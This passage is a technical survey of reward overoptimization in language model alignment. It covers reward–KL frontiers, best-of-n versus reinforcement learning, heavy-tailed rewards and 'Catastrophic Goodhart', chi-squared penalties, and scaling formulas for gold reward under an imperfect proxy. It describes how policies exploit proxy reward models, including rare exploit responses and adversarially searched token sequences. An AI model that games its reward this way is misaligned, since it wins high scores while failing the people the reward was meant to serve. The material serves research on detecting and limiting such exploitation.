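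It is more certain that reinforcement learning falls short. If the estimated frontier is too low, every method looks closer to the best achievable gain than it is, so PPO and GRPO are at least as far from the true frontier as the plots show. The percentages in the table don't compare gains at equal KL, though, because a run may have reached its highest gain well before the end of the range. The researchers say that both algorithms were substantially below the frontier at every KL divergence they tested.

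If the frontier followed a square root up to the estimated limit, the best policy would reach GRPO's highest gain on BeaverTails at 5.4 nats and the gain of the best PPO run plotted for TL;DR at 1.9 nats.

### Best-of-n when the reward is normal

A normal reward makes it possible to calculate how far best-of-n falls short, because both its gain and the frontier are known. The gain is the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution. With σ = 1 and no ties:

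| n | K (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Best gain at this K, √(2K) | Share | KL the best policy needs for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% | 1.56 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% | 7.42 |

Best-of-n falls short of the best achievable gain because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. When n is 100, it raises the probability of a response in the top 1 in 100,000 by almost the same factor as one in the top 1 in 10,000, whereas the tilted policy's factor keeps growing with the reward. The KL divergence that best-of-n wastes grows very slowly with n, at about half of ln(ln n), from 0.03 nats at n = 2 to 0.79 at n = 10,000.

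Best-of-n achieves a nearly constant share of the best achievable gain, so its gain also follows a square root closely, with a slightly lower slope. The ratio of gain to √K rises from 1.28 to 1.34 over the table, so a plot against √K would bend slightly upwards compared with a straight line through the origin. Gao and colleagues measured a slightly concave curve instead. The shortfall of best-of-n therefore can't explain that concavity, but a reward distribution with a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution could.

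*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, a rule for the λ of the tilted policy that best-of-n resembles:

λ ≈ σ / ( √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)) )

For n = 1,000, the rule gives λ = 0.32σ. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy with the same gain as best-of-1,000 has λ = 0.31σ, so the rule works well in this case.

### Other reward distributions

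Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, whereas the best policy also depends on how far apart their rewards are. Best-of-n can therefore match the best policy exactly only for certain reward distributions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that, for rewards without ties, there must be a maximum reward and the distance below it must follow an exponential distribution.

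Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. Tilting requires the logarithm of this factor to be linear in the reward, which is true only if ln u is linear in the reward. In that case, best-of-n equals the tilted policy with λ = s/(n−1) for every n, where s is the average distance of the reference policy's reward below its maximum.

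In this case best-of-n is optimal, but the gain does not follow a square root. The gain is s(1 − 1/n), which is 0.90s at n = 10, where the divergence is 1.40 nats. Quadrupling the divergence to 5.6 nats would double the gain under a square root, but here it raises the gain by only 11 percent because the gain is already near its maximum. A finding that best-of-n lies on the frontier therefore gives no evidence about whether the frontier is a square root.

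The best achievable gain also has an exact answer when rewards are evenly spread. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) studies the win rate, the probability that a response from the aligned policy scores higher than one from the reference policy. Using the win rate is the same as replacing each reward with its rank u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best policy then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means more drift.

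Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). At n = 2, its win rate is 66.7 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the best policy with the same divergence. At n = 10, the rates are 90.91 and 90.95 percent. Gui and colleagues found that the difference is always below one percentage point and is largest at n = 2. They chose the win rate because preference data show only which response is better, not by how much. Their result doesn't carry over to the mean reward, since two reward models can rank responses identically but have very different gaps between their scores.

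Small changes to best-of-n can narrow the gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. In a numerical comparison at equal expected reward, its KL divergence was almost no higher than the tilted policy's. Like best-of-n, it uses only how the candidates rank by reward, so it can't be this close to optimal for every reward distribution.

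### Long responses

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the tilted policy as responses grow longer. It assumes that the model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of token rewards. The number of candidates grows with length as n = e^(mδ), and the tilted policy is the one whose KL divergence from the original model is mδ nats, or δ per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

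The proof uses a lemma that applies to any policy. If a policy drifts no further than the tilted policy and its mean reward is at most ε lower, the KL divergence between the two is at most ε/λ. For example, under a normal reward with σ = 1, best-of-1,000 has a mean reward 0.20 below the tilted policy's and 1/λ is 3.44, so the two policies are 0.67 nats apart. Yang and colleagues show that most best-of-n responses have nearly the same mix of tokens as the tilted policy's. The two policies therefore have nearly the same reward per token, so by the lemma they must be close.

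The theorem is weaker than a claim that the two policies become identical, because it divides by the response length. Under a normal reward, best-of-10,000's excess of 0.79 nats is 0.006 nats per token in a 128-token response. An excess that grew slowly with length would still satisfy the theorem. The number of candidates required can also be impractically large. A 128-token response requires about 600 candidates at 0.05 nats per token, but 130 billion at 0.2.

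Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies numerically for randomly generated models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 figure may be partly due to the choice of rewards, which were logarithms of random probabilities. If those probabilities are uniform random numbers rescaled to add up to one, their logarithms have almost exactly the distribution for which best-of-n is optimal.

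Real tokens depend on the ones before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to Markov chains, in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward is now a sum of terms that each depend on two successive contexts. With n = e^(mδ), the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy still goes to zero.

A language model with a limited context window technically fits this description, but the theorem is about responses much longer than the chain's memory, and most responses are shorter than the window. The reward for a whole answer also may not be a sum of local terms. These theorems make it less surprising that best-of-n does well, but the evidence that it does well with real models comes from experiments.

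### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Gao and colleagues described reinforcement learning as far less KL-efficient than best-of-n. They attributed this to best-of-n searching close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats to K, but doubling the number of reinforcement learning steps roughly quadrupled K in their runs without a KL penalty.

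A policy moving along the frontier can also show that growth, so the growth alone doesn't mean KL is being wasted. KL is wasted on changes unrelated to the reward. Each update relies on a limited sample of responses, so it also moves the policy in random directions, and training on one prompt changes the answers to others. In the small-change approximation, a policy that gets three quarters of the best gain possible at its KL uses about 1.8 times the KL needed for the gain it gets.

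Best-of-n has an advantage over every training method because it uses the reward model to score n candidate answers to the very prompt it is answering. Reinforcement learning has to store the results of training in one set of weights, which then answer each new prompt with a single sample. However, reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. Best-of-n would need about 10²² candidates per answer to reach 50 nats, so the two methods can be compared only at the low end of the range that reinforcement learning covers.

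Gao and colleagues warned against comparing methods by KL, partly because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Comparison with the frontier avoids part of this objection, because it concerns only how much reward was possible at a given K. It doesn't show that the wasted KL did any harm, since an inefficient policy may have changed mostly in ways that no user would notice. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated KL didn't reflect, and they warned that policies with the same KL can behave very differently.

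### Could poor tuning explain the result?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. They tried 13 configurations of each algorithm on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR, mainly varying the penalty, the learning rate and, for GRPO, the number of responses per prompt. They tuned more thoroughly than Gao and colleagues, who mostly used default settings for PPO.

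The sweep suggests that PPO was not fully tuned. Across runs, its highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 on BeaverTails and from 0.011 to 0.214 on TL;DR. With this much variation, the best of 13 or 15 runs is unlikely to be the best PPO can achieve. PPO's listed batch size on BeaverTails was also only 32, compared with 256 for GRPO, and smaller batches generally make updates noisier.

The penalties in the PPO runs were probably also too small. If the frontiers follow a square root up to the estimated limits, their slopes at the right-hand end, which equal the matching values of λ, are 0.15 on BeaverTails and 0.024 on TL;DR. The largest PPO penalties in the sweep were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. Even at 0.05, the best policy for BeaverTails would lie at about 84 nats, far outside the plot. The plotted points would then be checkpoints from runs still moving toward an optimum beyond the plot,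 and such runs may not stay close to the frontier on the way.

A stronger penalty might have helped, since Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised PPO's proxy reward at a given KL divergence. A fairer test would choose λ so that the best policy has a KL divergence of, say, 5 nats, and train until the policy stops changing. For BeaverTails, that λ would be about 0.2. This reasoning assumes that the training code applied the penalty to unscaled rewards. It doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, which usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

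Tuning is a less convincing explanation for GRPO's lower gain on BeaverTails. Nine of the 13 runs peaked between 2.03 and 2.12, although their penalties differed by a factor of almost seven, while best-of-n gained 2.72. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings peaked at 1.909 and 2.104. This difference of about 10 percent gives some idea of the noise, and it is much smaller than the gap to best-of-n. However, all 13 runs used the same batch size and similar learning rates, so they don't rule out a better configuration.

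The choice of training method also matters. Gui and colleagues trained models to imitate best-of-n directly. For each prompt they took the best and worst of n responses from the reference policy. If the trained model really matched best-of-n, the log ratio π/π_ref would be higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

For n = 8, the target is 18.2 nats. Because the target is known in advance, training can push the model towards it without a separate penalty to tune. BoNBoN combines this objective with ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses.

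On dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the BoNBoN model imitated best-of-8 well. It achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods that changed response length about as little. Fine-tuning only on the best responses would also reproduce best-of-n in the ideal case, but in practice it barely improved on the reference policy. Training can therefore bring a single model much closer to best-of-n than some methods do. The comparison used win rate and length rather than reward and KL, so it doesn't show how much of the gap in the BeaverTails and TL;DR experiments a better algorithm could close.

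## When do the tails of the reward break the square root?

The square-root pattern fails when the reward's upper tail under the reference policy differs enough from a normal distribution's. The reward–KL frontier flattens if the tail is shorter, as it did for the three-response prompt, and rises faster than √K if the tail is longer. If the tail is heavy enough, the gain is unbounded even at a fixed KL divergence.

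The best reward gain at a given KL divergence depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A policy that keeps only the top fraction e^−K of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of K nats from it, and all its responses score at or above the cutoff. The best gain at K nats is therefore at least the distance from the mean reward to that cutoff. If the fraction of responses scoring more than x above the mean falls off roughly as e^(−x^θ), the cutoff lies about K^(1/θ) above the mean. When θ is at least 1, the best gain also grows at this rate for large K. It grows as √K for a normal reward (θ = 2), as the fourth root of K at θ = 4, and in proportion to K at θ = 1.

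### An exponential reward

The case θ = 1 has an exact solution. Let the reward be exponential with mean 1 and variance 1, so that a fraction e^−r of reference responses score above r. Multiplying the probabilities by e^(tr) gives another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1−t), as long as t is below 1. The gain is G = t/(1−t). The log ratio of the two policies is ln(1−t) + tr, and its average under the tilted policy is

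K = ln(1−t) + t/(1−t) = G − ln(1+G)

For small G, K is about G²/2, so the frontier starts as √(2K), the same as for a normal reward with equal variance. As G grows, the logarithm matters less, and the gain becomes almost proportional to K.

| n | K (nats) | Best gain for a normal reward, √(2K) | Best gain for an exponential reward | Gain of best-of-n, exponential reward | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
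| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 1.93 | 71% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 5.48 | 4.19 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 80% |

Best-of-100 gains far more than √(2K) here. This does not contradict the square-root bound, because an exponential reward is not sub-Gaussian for any σ. The sub-gamma bound does apply, and with both parameters equal to 1 it gives an upper bound of 6.30 on the gain.

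Best-of-n came within 10 percent of the frontier for normal rewards, but with an exponential tail it also falls clearly short of optimal. At 3.62 nats, the optimal tilted policy produces a one-in-a-million response about 18,000 times as often as the reference policy does, while best-of-100 produces it at most 100 times as often. With an exponential tail, such responses score high enough for this difference to matter. The tilted policy would need only 2.54 nats to match the reward of best-of-100.

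If the reward had exponential tails, the best-of-n gain would curve sharply upwards when plotted against √K. The gain divided by √K would more than double between n = 2 and n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues saw a slightly concave curve instead, which is evidence against exponential tails in their proxy rewards, at least over the range they sampled.

The restriction to t below 1 also matters for training. Since t = 1/λ, the penalized objective has no maximum if λ is 1 or less, so a policy can always improve its score by drifting further from the reference policy. With a real model, the policy would stop drifting at the highest reward that any response can get, but by then it may be very far from the reference.

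### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

A reward is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls off more slowly than every exponential, as it does when θ is below 1 or the tail follows a power law. Its exponential moments are then infinite, so no tilted policy exists and the equations for the frontier no longer apply.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

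The proof constructs such a policy from a desired gain g and a very high threshold s. The policy raises the total probability of responses that score above s to g/s and scales down the rest. The high-scoring responses average more than s, so the mean reward rises by roughly g or more. If a fraction q of reference responses score above s, the KL divergence is at most about (g/s)·ln(1/q). For a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than s, so the KL divergence goes to zero as s rises.

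The numbers depend heavily on the tail. In the table, g is 10 and s is one million, so one answer in 100,000 scores above a million.

| Fraction of reference responses above x | K needed (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tail, about e^(−x²/2) | 5 million | 10 |
| e^−x | 10 | 10 |
| e^−√x | 0.01 | 10 |
| x^−3 | 0.0003 | 15 |

With the third distribution, a gain of 10 is 2.2 standard deviations, while a normal reward could gain at most 0.14 standard deviations at 0.01 nats. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are practically the same as before. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, its mean can rise by at most 0.14, so users see almost no difference despite the large gain in the proxy reward.

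Kwa and colleagues turn this into a language model by reweighting whole responses according to their reward and computing each next-token probability from the reweighted distribution. This works because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the third row, the responses that earn the reward have a combined probability of e^−1000 under the reference policy, so reinforcement learning would never sample one by chance. It would have to reach them through intermediate steps that also raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow. They are more worried about training that caps K or adjusts the penalty to hold K at a target. Making a rare exploit more extreme then raises the reward without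 increasing K, so they think the gold gain would probably end up near zero.

They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no maximum. Then the gold reward of the optimal policy should grow without limit as the penalty goes to zero. The idea is that e^(t(gold + error)) factors into e^(t·gold) · e^(t·error), so tilting by the proxy also tilts the gold reward by the same t.

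But Kwa and colleagues' definition of light-tailed includes the exponential distribution, for which the result fails. Suppose the gold reward is normal with σ = 1 and the error is exponential with mean 1. An optimal policy exists only for t below 1, and its gold gain equals t. As t approaches 1, the proxy gain and K grow without bound, but the gold gain stays below 1. The result needs an error whose exponential moments are finite for every t. Kwa and colleagues make a stronger assumption of this sort in a related theorem about keeping only responses above a proxy threshold.

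In the heavy-tailed version of that model, the mean gold reward eventually returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, provided the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. This happens because an extremely high proxy reward is almost always due to a large error. Best-of-n behaves the same way for large n, because the winner is a draw from the responses that score above the runner-up. Its gold gain can therefore vanish as n grows, even though its proxy gain is finite for each n.

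### A bound that allows for heavy tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces the sub-Gaussian condition with a sub-Weibull one. Under this condition, the probability that the reward lies more than x from its mean is at most 2e^(−(x/C)^θ) for some scale C. Tails are sub-Gaussian when θ = 2, while θ = 1 allows exponential tails and θ < 1 allows heavy ones.

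The bound on the gain uses the Rényi divergence D_α with an order α above 1:

G ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + b)^(1/θ) + 2 )

where b depends on α and θ. In place of √K, the gain can grow as the 1/θ power of D_α, so for θ = 1/2 it can grow as the square. The bound says nothing useful about the start of the curve, because it still allows a gain of more than 2C when the policy hasn't changed at all.

Switching from KL to Rényi divergence makes a finite bound possible, because a power of π/π_ref grows much faster than log(π/π_ref). The policy in the third row of the table above has a K of 0.01 nats but a D₂ of about 977, so a modest limit on D₂ rules it out.

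For best-of-n, the paper shows that the gain grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), and that it grows at this rate when the reward has a matching Weibull tail. Since the KL divergence K is about ln n − 1, a Weibull tail with θ = 1/2 makes the gain roughly quadratic in K.

Even so, when the tails are heavy, the gain can grow without bound under a KL limit here too. The researchers consider a rule that picks the best of n candidates with a probability proportional to 1/ln n, and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the mutual information between the rule's choice and the rewards stays bounded, but at θ = 1/2 its gain grows at least in proportion to ln n. Anyone with enough samples could run this rule, unlike the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

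The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO against a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion, and scored the results with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The proxy scores looked roughly light-tailed, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and levelled off.

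This comparison has two limitations. The penalty coefficient was 1 for every order, and D_α is never smaller than K, so the Rényi penalties were stronger. A larger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. The transformation also changes more than the tail. Raising scores to the eighth power turns 0.5 into 0.004 and 2 into 256, which preserves the ranking but nearly erases the differences between ordinary answers.

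Another experiment produced heavier tails without transforming the scores. The researchers passed a policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so training could find token sequences that scored well but made no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than under Rényi penalties, and the gold score again rose and then fell. However, these tails are under the trained policy, while the bounds concern tails under the reference policy.

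### What chi-squared divergence controls

A much simpler bound covers every reward with a finite variance. It starts from the earlier result that the gain is the covariance of the reward and h = π/π_ref − 1, whose variance is the chi-squared divergence χ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

G ≤ σ√χ²

where σ is the ordinary standard deviation of the reward. For best-of-100, χ² is at most 49.25, which limits the gain to 7.02σ. The actual gain is 2.51σ for a normal reward, 4.19σ for an exponential one and 5.94σ for the reward with the tail e^−√x.

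For small changes, χ² is about 2K, and the bound agrees with the square-root pattern. For larger changes, χ² grows much faster than K. The tilted policy for a normal reward has χ² = e^(2K) − 1, which is about 8.9 million at 8 nats. The bound therefore allows a gain of 2,981σ, although the policy gains 4σ. The chi-squared bound covers many more rewards than the sub-Gaussian bound, but it is nearly useless for a well-behaved reward at high K.

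*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses χ² divergence to guarantee a gain in the gold reward. It assumes only that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation c > 0 under the reference policy. The two rewards may disagree by any amount on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

Scale both rewards to mean zero and variance one. The proxy is then c times the gold reward plus √(1−c²) times a remainder that has variance one and is uncorrelated with the gold reward. No policy can raise the mean of the remainder by more than √χ². Whatever part of the proxy gain the remainder can't account for must come from the gold reward, so

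gold gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1−c²)·χ²) ) / c

with both gains in standard deviations.

When c = 0.9 and the proxy is normally distributed, best-of-10 gains 1.54 on the proxy, and the formula guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.71. Best-of-100 gains 2.51 on the proxy, but √χ² rises to 7.02 and the guarantee falls to −0.61, so the formula no longer rules out a loss. If the two rewards were jointly normal, best-of-100 would gain 2.26 on the gold reward.

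The same argument works with KL when the remainder is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. Replacing √χ² with √(2K) gives a guarantee of 1.48 for best-of-100. KL therefore gives the better guarantee when the proxy's errors have short tails, but it gives no guarantee when they have heavy tails.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference using the log ratio of the two policies. As it increases, the KL penalty on a response grows linearly and the χ² penalty grows exponentially. In the table of heavy-tailed examples, an answer that became e^988 times as likely added almost nothing to K because it was still rare, but it would add an enormous amount to χ².

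One experiment compared KL and χ² penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, and χ² also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients across the environments tested.

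Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider a reward model trained on a fixed set of preferences. Its accuracy is known only for responses like those in the data, which come from the reference policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average error under π is at most √(1+χ²) times the root-mean-square error under π_ref. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, best-of-100 can have an average error of up to 0.71. A χ² penalty therefore restrains the policy in proportion to how unreliable the reward model might have become.

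Their algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of π/π_ref as an implicit reward, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's own χ². The amount DPO needs depends on the worst policy in the class. In one constructed example with N comparisons, the loss shrinks as 1/√N for χPO, but only as 1/ln N for DPO at any penalty strength.

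On TL;DR summaries, χPO and DPO performed about equally well at a standard setting, with win rates of 56.5 and 55.8 percent. With a penalty coefficient a tenth as large and four passes over the data, χPO still won 51.6 percent of comparisons, while DPO won 0.5 percent. Because χPO applies both a KL and a χ² penalty, the same coefficient restrains it more than it restrains DPO. Like the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, these suggest that a χ² penalty is easier to tune, but they don't show a clear advantage over a well-chosen KL penalty.

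The drawback is that the combined penalty lets the policy change much less. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty coefficient is λ, the best policy under KL can make a response up to about e^(R/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/λ, up to a constant. When R/λ = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

This hardly matters if good answers are already fairly common, but matters a great deal if they are rare. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always solves it, but keeps the same mix of correct answers, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a χ² of 999. At one in a million, the KL divergence only doubles to 13.8 nats, while χ² rises to about a million. A χ² penalty doesn't distinguish rare correct answers from rare exploits, so it suppresses both.

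### Which tails do measured rewards have?

A real reward model can score only finitely many responses, so its reward is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to its maximum.

They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. In the most relevant test, a Llama chat model wrote 16,000 short responses, each continuing from five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores were approximately normal with a longer lower tail, which would bend the frontier slightly downwards, the opposite of the exponential example.

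Both models also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The OpenAssistant scores again looked normally distributed. The Starling scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was exponential or heavier. Random tokens poorly represent text sampled from a reference policy, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary alignment.

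Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the researchers also searched for them with an algorithm designed to attack language models. Their best sequence scored 2.24 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that returned it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026 points. For a gain of one point at the same rate, the sequence would have to score around 100. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better one might exist.

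Light tails alone wouldn't support the square root, because an exponential reward also has light tails and its frontier becomes linear. The approximately normal shape of the Starling scores is stronger evidence, but those scores are pooled over many prompts. Pooling can hide a long tail on a few prompts. It can also produce heavier tails than any single prompt has, because a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads has heavier tails than a single normal distribution.

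*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail for each prompt instead. It draws N responses, measures how far the top scores rise above a cutoff, and selects more cautiously if the tail looks heavy. The measurement uses the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the top scores' ratios to the cutoff. Adding a constant to every score changes these ratios. A score of 0.9 against a cutoff of 0.8 contributes 0.12, but if every score were one point higher, it would contribute 0.05. Preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point, so the estimate partly depends on how the developer normalized the scores.

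Sample size limits these tests, as it limits estimates of the frontier. The 16,000 Starling scores reach about 9.7 nats into the tail, which is far enough for best-of-n at any practical n but not for reinforcement learning at 50 nats.

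## What happens to the gold reward when the proxy is imperfect?

The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for this curve, and one of them correctly predicted results at much larger n than in the data they had used to choose it. Later theory explains why the rise is slower and why the gain levels off when preference data are limited, but it explains the fall less well.

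### Two formulas for the gold reward

With d = √K, the formulas are

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

The positive constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold gain reaches its maximum of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The best-of-n gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning gain returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak.

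Gao and colleagues published their constants only as plots, so the table uses invented values. It sets α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| K (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.45 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.78 |
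| 20 | – | – | 1.79 (peak) |
| 36 | – | – | 1.70 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.79 |

With these values, a developer who uses 22,000 candidates per answer gets no more gold reward than one who uses six. The reinforcement learning curve is much flatter around its peak, so stopping somewhat too late lowers the gold reward only slightly.

### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before they had any data beyond n = 1,000, so their later test at n = 60,000 was an advance prediction. The curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. But KL divergence grows slowly with n under best-of-n. Raising n sixtyfold increased K from about 6 to 10 nats and d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extended the range of d, the variable in the formula, by only about 30 percent.

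The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker because the researchers had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula. They fitted its constants to the low-KL part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest of the run.

This formula's infinite slope at zero also makes it fail near the reference policy. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41d, but the curve in the table exceeds that limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite initial slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), and the best fits had small γ, for which the power behaves much like a logarithm. The formula therefore describes the middle and end of a run well, but it gives no evidence about whether the gold reward initially grows as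 the square root of KL divergence.

α means something different for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, it is the initial slope of the gain against √K, while for reinforcement learning it is the predicted gain at one nat, because ln d is zero at d = 1.

### Larger reward models and more data

In the main experiment, only the size of the proxy varied. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. With a smaller β, the gold score peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence. A developer could therefore, in principle, fit the trend on small reward models and forecast the best gold score for a large one.

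The forecast for reinforcement learning is sensitive to β because β appears inside an exponential. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09. For best-of-n, the same 25 percent cut moves the peak only from 4 to 7.1 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.00 to 1.33.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend in the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Repetition didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 from one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. (Guessing gives ln 2, or 0.693.)

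Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the usual 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This suggests that a more capable policy does not exploit the proxy sooner, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

### Noise lowers the slope

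Gao and colleagues interpret α and β as two different ways for a proxy to fail, using categories that Manheim and Garrabrant had proposed in 2018. One is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normal with variances σ² and τ², responses with a proxy score of x have an average gold reward of

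mean gold + (x − mean proxy) · σ²/(σ² + τ²)

For policies that select only by proxy score, such as best-of-n and the tilted policy, the gold gain is therefore a fixed fraction of the proxy gain. With σ = τ = 1, the best policy at a KL divergence of 8 nats gains 5.66 on the proxy and 2.83 on the gold reward. Optimizing the gold reward directly would gain 4 at the same KL divergence.

Noise of this kind makes the gold line less steep but never bends it downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to noise. This explanation works better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, where α isn't a slope.

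A misleading correlation can have a similar effect. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then raises the proxy reward without making answers more informative.

### Unfamiliar responses bend the curve

The measured gold reward did fall, so there must be some other kind of error. Kwa and colleagues proved that an error with heavy tails could cause a fall even if it were independent of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

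We can illustrate this with the three-response example by moving a probability of 0.001 from A to a new response D, which has a gold reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 4. The proxy is correct for A, B and C. The table shows the exponentially tilted policy for this proxy.

| λ | K (nats) | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Mean gold reward if the gold reward were optimized at the same λ |
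|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2% | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 9% | 1.88 | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 18% | 2.17 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| 0.33 | 4.30 | 65% | 3.27 | 0.67 | 1.92 |
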